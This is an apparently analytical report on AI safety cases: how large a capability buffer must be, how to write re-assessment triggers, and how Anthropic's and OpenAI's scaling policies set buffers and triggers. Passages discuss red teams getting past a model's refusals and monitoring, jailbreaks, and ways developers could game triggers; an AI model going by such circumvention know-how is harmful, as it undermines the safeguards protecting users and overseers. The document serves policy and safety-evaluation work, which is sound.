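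Experts can also set a threshold for the wrong event. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this speedup could also contribute to the danger. A buffer of any size would therefore have been in the wrong place if it was measured from full automation.

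METR also found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. This evidence came later, so Anthropic could not have used it to judge how much headroom it had when it made the argument.

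### Errors in the growth rate

Once the developer has subtracted the shortfall and the immediate gains, the growth rate determines how long the remaining headroom lasts. The validity period in years is the logarithm of that headroom divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In the worked example, the remaining headroom is 4.5 with the median gain from fine-tuning and 3 with the cautious figure.

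| Yearly growth from scaffolding and prompting | Period if fine-tuning adds a factor of 2 | Period if it adds a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26 months | 19 months |
| 3 times | 16 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 25 times | 6 months | 4 months |

If a year brings as much progress as two years used to, a yearly factor of 5 becomes 25 and the validity period halves. An error in a one-off factor can matter as much when little headroom remains. If the elicitation shortfall were 4 instead of 2, for example, the cautious period would fall from eight months to three.

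Lifland and colleagues offer one of the few published estimates of g. They counted enhancements that cost at most 10% of the original training and make each answer at most 100 times as expensive, and estimated their combined gain at successive dates up to late 2023. That gain grew about tenfold a year, or between 4 and 40 times a year under other defensible assumptions about how much the enhancements overlap. Because the estimate includes fine-tuning, a developer using it should drop the separate factor for that. The headroom left in the worked example after the shortfall, a factor of 9, would then last 7 to 19 months, with a central value of 11 or 12.

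They ask readers not to take the figure too seriously. Rising spending on enhancements inflates the trend, while they missed techniques whose gains nobody had measured. They also combined results from different models. A single model should eventually stop improving, because no enhancement could plausibly make GPT-2 as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. They mainly conclude that forecasters need experiments on a fixed model.

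Even with better data, it is unclear which years to use to estimate the trend. METR (2026) calculates that the time horizon of new models doubled every 196.5 days over its whole record, but every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. The 7.4-fold gap between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the 20-hour limit would close in about 19 months at the slower rate and a little over 12 months at the faster one. Epoch AI's analysis of four capability measures found acceleration in three of them, with reasoning models bringing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster than that of other models. It couldn't determine the exact rate because several other curves fitted the individual measures about as well.

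A constant growth rate can't represent a sudden jump in capability. In the worked example with cautious figures, a sudden doubling after the third month would immediately push the model over the threshold, although the smooth forecast doesn't reach it until the eighth month. The developer can include a separate factor for jumps in the buffer, but the safety case then covers a shorter period.

The rate of improvement can also change while a safety case is in force. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR considered it plausible that the rate was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The public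 can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

METR's estimate concerns new models, and gains from better scaffolds for an existing model may not have sped up as much. If they did, a case meant to last eight months at the old rate would last about four, or from just under three to just over six across METR's range. The developer should therefore state the growth rate it assumed and the data behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks Google DeepMind for the forecasts behind the width of its "safety buffer" for a similar reason.

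### When no headroom is left

Suppose the next version of the model in the worked example has a measured capability level three times as high, so that its threshold is 6 times the measured level. The shortfall of 2 and the cautious fine-tuning gain of 3 multiply to 6, which leaves no room for later gains, so the safety case would not be valid for any length of time. Withdrawing the fine-tuning service would restore a factor of 3, enough for about eight months. If the developer won't do that, it has to abandon the inability argument.

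Something like this may already have happened with AI research. After METR's report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was Cotra's own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy. Nine months earlier, the company had still been arguing from inability.

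For far more dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could rely on safeguards that work, or on grounds for thinking that the system would not choose to do serious harm. An argument from safeguards needs a buffer too, because people keep finding ways around them. The developer can measure a safeguard by the effort needed to defeat it, and the condition becomes:

effort the red team needed ÷ red team's shortfall ÷ later weakening > effort the attacker would spend

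To use invented figures again, suppose specialists took 240 hours to find a reliable way past the model's refusals and monitoring, and the attackers of concern would give up after 20. Getting past the safeguards then takes 12 times as long as those attackers would spend. A better red team might have needed half the time, which would reduce the factor to 6. Starting from that lower figure, the safeguards would last about 20 months if new public techniques cut the required effort to a third every year, and about nine months if they cut it to a tenth.

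A smooth decline is even less plausible here than it was for scaffolding, because once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only a few minutes. The developer therefore also has to estimate how quickly it would notice and block the method, and how much harm users could do in the meantime. Noticing and blocking it could take hours or days with a hosted model, but the developer can't block it at all once the weights are published.

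Capability forecasts still matter after the argument has changed. A more capable model gives more help to anyone who gets past the safeguards, and may also help them get past. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers "capability improvements after the risk assessment" in the same assessment as the chance that people will circumvent, deactivate or subvert its protective measures. If the example model's hacking skill doubled, as measured in effective compute, the developer would have to repeat the red-team exercise with the stronger model, even if no one had found a new way past the safeguards.

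## Writing the triggers for a new safety case

A buffer helps only if the developer notices when later gains are using it up and then acts. Buhl and colleagues recommend updating a safety case at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. They mention a new jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) as one possible trigger but don't suggest wording for triggers. The clauses below are one possible wording for the hacking model, which solves 30 of 100 exercises and has allowances of 15 for scaffolding and prompting and 5 for training.

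| Kind of trigger | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Date | This case expires twelve months after the capability tests it relies on. |
| Extra training | We will prepare a new case before any run that takes total training since those tests above 5 × 10^22 operations. |
| Measured rise | We will retest the model every quarter with the best public scaffold, and prepare a new case if its average score over ten runs reaches 45. |
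| Named event | We will review this case within two weeks if we add a kind of tool that the evaluators did not test, open the model to a new group of users, or learn of a public technique that beats our best result so far by five exercises or more. |
| Officer's judgement | The safety officer will order a review whenever they doubt a claim in this case, and will give written reasons for refusing a colleague's request for one. |

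An expiry date requires no measurement, so it still works when attackers keep a technique secret or the tests are faulty. It doesn't help if capabilities jump suddenly long before that date. The developer also has to justify the length of the period, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask for this justification. The easiest way to cheat is to extend the period, either by reissuing the case after a light review or by counting from the release instead of the end of testing. If the tests ended in January and the release was in April, counting from the release adds three months.

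The limit on extra training is 0.05% of pre-training compute, the level at which the trial runs added about 5 exercises. This limit doesn't catch gains from new scaffolds, training by outsiders or unusually well-chosen data. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger can also improve the system without training it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes that don't alter the weights, including new system prompts, retrieval systems, tools and computation budgets.

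A retest can catch any gain that affects the test score, whatever its source. It misses skills that the exercises don't cover, and a gain that arrives just after one quarterly retest goes unnoticed until the next. The developer can also keep the score low by putting little effort into elicitation. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for a reference test while behaviour it doesn't cover drifts. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they don't expect this to eliminate the problem.

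There is also no consensus yet on what change in capability should require a new certificate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A developer whose safety case includes a buffer can at least derive its limit from the capability gain the buffer allows for. It can get an earlier warning by testing for what Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls precursory capabilities, which are skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. For example, if every serious attack requires moving from one computer to another, a model's first success at that step is worth a review even if its total score has barely changed.

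Triggers based on named events catch sudden changes, including those that leave the weights untouched, but they miss gradual progress and any event nobody thought to list. A developer can also avoid them by stretching definitions, for instance by describing a new tool as an extension of an old one. The words "learn of" create another loophole, because a developer can avoid learning of public techniques by not looking for them, so the clause needs to commit the developer to searching for them.

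An officer can respond to a combination of weak signals that the written rules don't cover, but only if colleagues report them. The officer may also come under pressure to stay quiet, so they should have the power to bring a re-assessment forward but never to postpone one. Some clauses that look objective also depend on someone's judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer no marks for evaluation frequency because the developer promised only "ongoing" evaluations and new ones before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". A safety case should name the person who decides which updates are major.

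### Acting on whichever trigger fires first

No single trigger covers everything that could happen to the hacking model in a year. With retests in months three, six, nine and twelve, the triggers would work as follows.

| What happens | First trigger to fire | If the developer had left that trigger out |
|---|---|---|
| A new public scaffold raises the score to 48 in month five | Named event, in month five | Retest, in month six |
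| Public scaffolds add two exercises every month | Retest, in month nine | Date, in month twelve |
| The developer plans a large run on general text | Extra training, before the run | Date, if the hacking score hardly moves |
| Users report near misses of a kind the tests don't cover | Officer's judgement | Date, in month twelve |
| A criminal group keeps a better scaffold secret | Date, in month twelve | None |

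*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise recommends basing the frequency of evaluations on both a fixed period and the change in effective compute. Acting on whichever trigger fires first produces more false alarms. If each of the five triggers had a 10% chance of firing needlessly during the year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 41%. The developer can tolerate this if a trigger first leads to a short review, and the developer writes a new case only when the review finds a reason for one.

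The developer also has to treat a change to the triggers as a change to the safety case. *Silent Revision* (2026), which looks for unannounced changes in developers' safety frameworks, found that one developer had introduced reporting every three to six months without mentioning that it had dropped its trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute.

### Counting from the last full assessment

Suppose a developer promises to write a new safety case whenever an update makes its model at least 1.5 times as capable, measured in effective compute. It then releases five updates, each 1.4 times as capable as the version before. No single update triggers a new case, but together they multiply capability by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

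In the worked example, the elicitation shortfall and the median gain from fine-tuning bring the model to 4 times its measured level. Five such updates would multiply that by about 5.4, to about 21.5 times the measured level, which is over the threshold of 18 even without better scaffolding. If the developer had compared each version with the one in the last full assessment, the trigger would have fired at the second update, when the total increase was a factor of 1.96.

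Small steps are also hard to detect. For the hacking model, a factor of 1.4 adds about three solved exercises. If each version attempts the 100 exercises only once, two versions can differ by up to 13 by chance alone, so every update would probably pass a check for statistically significant changes. The combined rise of nearly 15 would show up in a comparison with the original.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for systems that change continually. In its example, the developer argues that an updated system shows "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks compared with the prior version or an alternative system. If a developer used the same test for dangerous capabilities, comparing each update only with the prior version, a series of small rises could all pass even if they added up to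 a large one. The developer would also benefit from poor testing, because a smaller test detects fewer significant differences. It is safer to require the developer to show that the rise since the last full assessment is below the limit, because a weak test then makes the case harder to pass.

Aviation has a similar problem, called practical drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing. To let a runway handle more aircraft, its operators might allow it to stray further from the centre line in good weather, or wait longer before switching off a faulty vision system. Each relaxation seems harmless because no accident follows, but the aircraft may end up operating at a higher risk than anyone approved. Denney and Pai therefore compare the current risk with an approved baseline. In an AI safety case,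 only a full assessment should reset that baseline.

### Leaving time to prepare the new case

The cautious estimate in the worked example gave a buffer of eight months. If preparing and reviewing a new case takes three months, the developer must start by month five. Three months is realistic, since the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case needed that long for the review alone, with six people each working about one day a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that its lightest type of audit will take a few weeks and the next level will take months.

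The developer has to lower its limit on measured gains for the same reason. In the worked example, scaffolding could improve the model by a factor of 3 before the case failed, and the cautious growth rate was a factor of 5 a year. At that rate, gains grow by a factor of about 1.5 in three months, so work on the new case must begin when the measured gain reaches a factor of 2. With monthly retests, a rise can go unnoticed for another month, which lowers the limit to about 1.75.

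In the hacking example, the developer's allowance for scaffolding is 1.25 exercises a month. If the developer retests monthly and needs three months to write a new case, the model's score could rise by another 5 exercises before the case is ready. The retest limit should therefore be 40 instead of 45. With quarterly retests, it would have to be 37. The current case still expires at twelve months, but work on the next one has to start by month nine.

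Evidence also ages during review. In the worked example, a case begun in month five and approved in month eight may rely on tests from month five. If its buffer also lasts eight months from those tests, it runs out in month 13, so work on the next case must start in month ten. The developer then has to prepare a case every five months instead of every eight. Repeating the main tests shortly before approval recovers some of this time. If the buffer lasted only three months, a new case without fresh tests would already be out of date when the reviewers approved it.

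*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a model that relies on safeguards. Its hypothetical developer may need a month to correct a dangerous deployment, so it acts on a forecast of the risk one month ahead. In a simulation with illustrative figures, a jailbreak that works for any request suddenly appeared. The risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices needed time to carry out an attack. A month's delay would be acceptable in that case, but far too long if a user could cause large-scale harm within days.

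### What to monitor between assessments

The monthly retest can use a small, fixed set of exercises if the developer runs it with two scaffolds, the one from the original assessment and the best current public one. A higher score with the original scaffold suggests that the model has changed. The score with the public scaffold also reflects progress by outsiders. If the scores, scaled to 100 exercises, are 31 and 38 respectively, the model itself has gained about one exercise and better scaffolding has added seven.

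A change in grading can hide a change in the model. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores stopped rising, although the adjusted scores showed the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. A developer that replaces the person or model grading its hacking exercises can check for this by having the new grader score the old model's answers too.

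Zhang and Esposito also derive a rule for how often to test. If sampling error is small, the best interval is

√(2 × cost of a test ÷ (cost of uncertainty × rate of drift)).

The rate of drift is the variance that unexplained changes add each week. If it quadruples, the developer should test twice as often. For the interviewing agent, uncertainty took about five weeks to grow as large as the largest observed effect of a software release. That estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes, whereas the formula assumes gradual drift. It still suggests that a light re-assessment every three months, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes, may be too infrequent for a system that changes often.

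The test needs its own triggers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks test designers to define in advance when they will reconsider a test, such as when models solve nearly all of it or its contents have leaked into training data. The developer in the hacking example could replace any exercise whose solution appears online, and run the old and new versions of the test side by side once so that scores remain comparable.

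A named employee should track outside results by searching for new techniques on a fixed schedule and recording what they tried. In the safeguards example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and also buys jailbreaks on black markets. The developer in the hacking example could offer a similar reward for any scaffold that beats its best score.

The training log should record the computation, data and resulting version for every run since the last full assessment, along with changes to prompts and tools. A model's public name does not reliably identify its version. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from its files. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the system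 is the one they tested.

### Matching the response to the finding

Most findings don't justify a whole new case. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose subject, conditions or assumptions it changes. How much to retest depends on the stakes and how well the developer understands the change. Four findings about the hacking model show the range of responses.

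| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The retest score is 33 in month four, slightly below the forecast | Confirm the old case and record the result |
| Solutions to six exercises appear online | Replace the exercises and amend the claim about the test |
| The retest score reaches 40 in month eight | Start a new case and leave access as it is |
| The retest score reaches 48 in month five | Restrict access and start a new case |

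In the last row, the model has gained 18 exercises in five months. If it continues at that pace for the three months a new case takes, it will reach about 59. The allowance of 5 for additional training would take it to 64, past the threshold of 60. Pausing all training would bring the forecast back to 59, which leaves almost no room for error, so the developer could also lower the cap on computation per answer or allow access only to customers it has vetted. The pace may slow if a single new scaffold accounts for most of the gain, but the developer can't yet know whether it will.

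Restrictions work only if the developer has prepared for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls for the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, so customers' contracts have to allow withdrawal. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release.

A developer may be tempted to choose the lightest response every time. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors flag or downgrade a certificate as soon as a material change occurs, pending review, so the developer can't keep full approval by letting the review drag on. Amendments can also add up, as small updates do, so the safety case could require a full assessment after, say, the third amendment.

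### Safety cases that developers update continuously

Some researchers want to replace occasional rewriting with a safety case that changes with the system. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for this approach, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, already requires developers to monitor indicators that could reveal violations of their safety claims. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar pattern called continuous recertification, in which monitoring triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

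Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which to measure the metric. One indicator for their taxiing aircraft allows no more than one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. They link every indicator to the claims and assumptions it bears on, so engineers can trace a bad reading to the affected parts of the argument.

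The hacking developer could do the same. Its main claim, that the model will not give a non-expert real help during the year, depends on four others:

- The model could solve 30 exercises on test day.
- Scaffolding and prompting will add at most 15.
- Additional training will add at most 5.
- A model must solve 60 exercises to give real help.

Suppose the score in month six is 42 with the best public scaffold but still 30 with the original one. A program that stores the links would flag the scaffolding claim and the main claim, but not the other three. If the score with the original scaffold had risen to 36, the program would flag the training claim as well. An error found in the original tests would affect the test-day claim and the main claim.

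According to *ACCESS* (2024), engineers mostly trace such effects by hand, sometimes without any record of the links. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI systems may change too quickly for manual tracing, and warns that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that engineers label each reopened claim with the cost of renewing its evidence, automate the work for low-impact claims, and review high-stakes claims themselves. In the hacking case, a program could rerun the exercises every month, but experts would have to reconsider whether 60 is the right threshold.

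These methods are at an early stage. Lee and colleagues include a pattern for continuously changing systems, but they tested a different one in their case study of a government tool for assessing tenders. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves open how monitoring results should change the probability that a safety case is correct. A developer can know which claim is in doubt without knowing how much the danger has increased, so Denney and Pai also connect their indicators to a model of risk. The buffer calculation can serve this purpose. A gain of 12 exercises in six months suggests 24 in a year, and with 5 more for training the model would reach 59.

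Continuous updating also makes it easy to raise a limit whenever a score approaches it. The developer should keep an unaltered copy of the approved case, and any higher limit should need approval from someone who did not propose it. Pistillo adds that safety cases should inform the company's general safety policy. If scaffolding improves one model faster than expected, the developer probably needs larger allowances for its other models too.

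### The risk of a paper exercise

Frequent re-assessment may turn into a formality. Habli and colleagues cite a review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 and highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming bureaucratic exercises. Staff who confirm the same document every month and never find a problem will probably read it less carefully each time. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Outside reviews are also expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for its lightest type of audit and $1 million or more for the next level.

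Long gaps between safety cases cause a similar problem. Feakins and colleagues cite an older criticism of safety cases as "shelf-ware", documents that nobody uses once the system is in service. A late case can also increase risk. In the worked example, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 10% after ten months to 21% after twelve. If a model over the threshold has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a two-month delay adds about 0.11 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Spending $1 million on an extra audit to avoid that delay would be worthwhile if a catastrophe would cause more than about $900 million in damage. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case counted losses above $1 billion as severe harm, so the audit would be just worth its price at the bottom of that range. The 1% is an invented figure, and at 0.1% the damage would have to exceed about $9 billion.

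This calculation supports starting full cases early, but not writing one every month. Zhang and Esposito show that, in their model, evaluation has no value if the firm cannot respond to the result or has fixed its response in advance. A simple monthly retest is worth running if a bad score leads to action. If the company will keep the model on sale regardless, even an elaborate annual review is a formality. The developer can test its process by secretly giving the monitoring team a scaffold that adds ten exercises. If the team misses the gain, or reports it and nothing happens, more frequent retests will not solve the problem.

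## How developers' policies have set buffers and triggers

Several developers have published safety policies that set buffers and triggers, and some have since had to apply them to models close to a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented, because the company has kept a change log through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version stated its buffer as a number, which Anthropic dropped 13 months later.

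### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) based its first policy loosely on the safety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its models at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy required stronger safeguards for such a model, and Anthropic promised to pause training if those safeguards were not ready.

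A model also counted as level 3 if someone could give it one of these abilities for less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic included prompting, scaffolding and tools in this calculation as well as fine-tuning. A model's refusals could not keep it at level 2, because an attacker could almost certainly train them away within the 1%. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have fallen under the limit, but Minerva's extra training, at about 10%, would have exceeded it. The rule covered only techniques that Anthropic knew of when it ran the tests, so the company needed another way to allow for methods invented later.

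Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the capability level it feared, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue safely during the tests.

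Suppose the warning level is 1 and the dangerous level is 6. A model tests just below 1, so training continues, and by the next test the model may have reached almost 4. The dangerous level is then only about 1.5 times the model's level (6 / 4).

A single missed technique could easily exceed that margin. Most enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and a gain of 5 would take the model from 4 to 20, more than three times the dangerous level. Even METR's modest improvement to GPT-4, worth roughly a doubling of training compute, would take the model to about 8. Techniques that evaluators already use in their tests don't use up the margin, because the measured level includes their effect. A model that stops training after the first test keeps the full factor of 6, which is enough for one typical enhancement.

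Testing every three months limited how long new techniques could accumulate between tests. If enhancements improve a model by a factor of g each year, they improve it by a factor of g^(1/4) in three months, which stays below the margin of 1.5 as long as g is below about 5. At the tenfold yearly rate that Lifland and colleagues estimated, the margin would last about two months.

Anthropic's policy also said that if better elicitation showed a deployed model could pass the warning tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The company expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. For more dangerous models, it suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute, or using a larger buffer to allow for progress in elicitation. Testing at every doubling would have left a factor of 3 to spare instead of 1.5.

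### Six months and no stated buffer

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, removed both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. The company still wanted a precise buffer eventually, but did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to predict how large it should be.

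Anthropic had also struggled to follow its own rules. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortcomings from the first year:

- In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers.
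- One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.

The company considered the resulting risk minimal. It argued that capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

The new policy kept the fourfold trigger and extended the time limit to six months. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no metric for the effect of these methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order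 an assessment.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so small updates did not reset the baseline. However, it applied the two limits separately, so a model could improve almost fourfold through training and also benefit from nearly six months of new scaffolds without reaching either limit. If the gains multiply, the largest increases that could go unassessed are as follows.

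| Yearly gain from enhancements | Fourfold training limit, tests every three months | Fourfold training limit, tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 3 times | 5.3 times | 6.9 times |
| 5 times | 6.0 times | 8.9 times |
| 10 times | 7.1 times | 12.6 times |

With tests every three months, a sixfold buffer is large enough if enhancements add no more than a factor of 5 a year, but with tests every six months the limit falls to a factor of 2.25 a year. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests in the same revision that removed the buffer, so it never had to show that the buffer was large enough for the longer interval.

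The company lengthened the interval because three-month deadlines had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This may have been a good decision. If enhancements triple a model's effective compute each year, three more months multiply it by about 1.3. Evaluators who use the extra time to find one important technique could correct a much larger error.

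Anthropic required informal forecasts instead of a buffer. Staff had to estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of tests. The company hoped to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit the increase to less than fourfold until the stronger safeguards were in place.

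Anthropic's main protection against a poor forecast was its rule to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not rule this out. It expected there might be long periods when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold, but still could not rule out the danger to its satisfaction.

### The dispute over the 2024 change

Critics thought the new version was weaker. A researcher at SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced measurable definitions with descriptions. The first policy had defined early signs of self-replication as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. The second had a threshold for AI research that a model would cross if it could automate an entry-level researcher's job or dramatically accelerate progress. Because Anthropic would decide later how to show that a model was below the threshold, the critic feared that it could loosen the standard as its models improved.

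Others replied that the old definitions had been less precise than they looked. Anthropic had called the self-replication tasks placeholders and was almost certain that it would change them substantially. The 50% figure therefore meant little to anyone who didn't know how hard the final tasks would be.

The timing rules were also open to interpretation. The first policy did not make clear whether Anthropic had to start or finish its tests within three months. The second had a clearer six-month limit, but Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had reached that limit. Critics wanted a firm date for starting the assessment.

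Anthropic had stated publicly that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee who had worked on the new policy later corrected this, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

The employee may well have been right about the risk, but that depends on how large the shortfall was compared with the headroom. Anthropic published neither figure, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to show that the headroom was at least a factor of 6.

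### Judgement in place of numbers

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were no longer comfortably below its thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling out that ability was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

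In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish.

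Under the previous rule, this uncertainty required Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards. It did so at level 3 in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. At higher levels, it feared that there would be some requirements one company could not meet alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

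Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if crossing a threshold leads to very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed, which can distort its judgement. The rule for doubtful cases makes the problem worse, because the company must act before it is sure. Anthropic responded by dropping its implied promise to pause unilaterally and turning many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

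Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, uses a regular schedule and the company's judgement to decide when a new analysis is due. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

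Anthropic does not define "significantly" numerically. It also dropped the fourfold trigger without mentioning this in the announcement of version 3.0. This appears to be the unannounced change that *Silent Revision* found. The new schedule is otherwise at least as strict as the old six-month limit. Because each report covers every public model, it gives Anthropic an occasion to reconsider an old model that new scaffolds have made more capable.

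The missing trigger matters most when progress speeds up. The new policy gives an example in which training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so a six-month deadline arrives first. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute rises 81-fold in a year. The fourfold trigger would then be reached in less than four months, while a six-month gap between reports would allow a ninefold increase. This concern is not just theoretical, because METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by autumn 2026. Anthropic could publish a separate analysis earlier, but only if it judged the new model to be significantly more capable.

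The baseline has become less demanding too. Version 2.2 compared a new model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Under version 3.4, a model needs only an analysis in its system card, the document that accompanies its release, to become part of the baseline. A series of modestly improved models could therefore go without a separate analysis if each had a system card covering the relevant risks. The next Risk Report limits how long this can continue.

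Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress constant or slowing. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision can change how far a model is below the threshold, even if the model stays the same.

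Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later took a more positive view. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and they value the reports for covering internal models and explaining Anthropic's reasoning. They also note that the older policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

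Williams and Freund remain concerned about self-reporting because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out information important to assessing the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has also been able to request a review.

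Evaluation methods are too immature to measure a sixfold buffer, which is a good reason to stop claiming one. Their immaturity is a weaker reason to drop the fourfold trigger, because a trigger only determines when to look more closely. A rough measure is often good enough for that, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary assessment. Numbers also make failures visible. Anthropic's first policy specified a deadline and a buffer, so the company could report in 2024 that it had missed the deadline and not established the buffer. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is not "significantly more capable".

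### OpenAI's thresholds and stage reviews

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. The framework's provision for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level acts as a buffer, but one without a fixed size, because how early it takes effect depends on the forecast.

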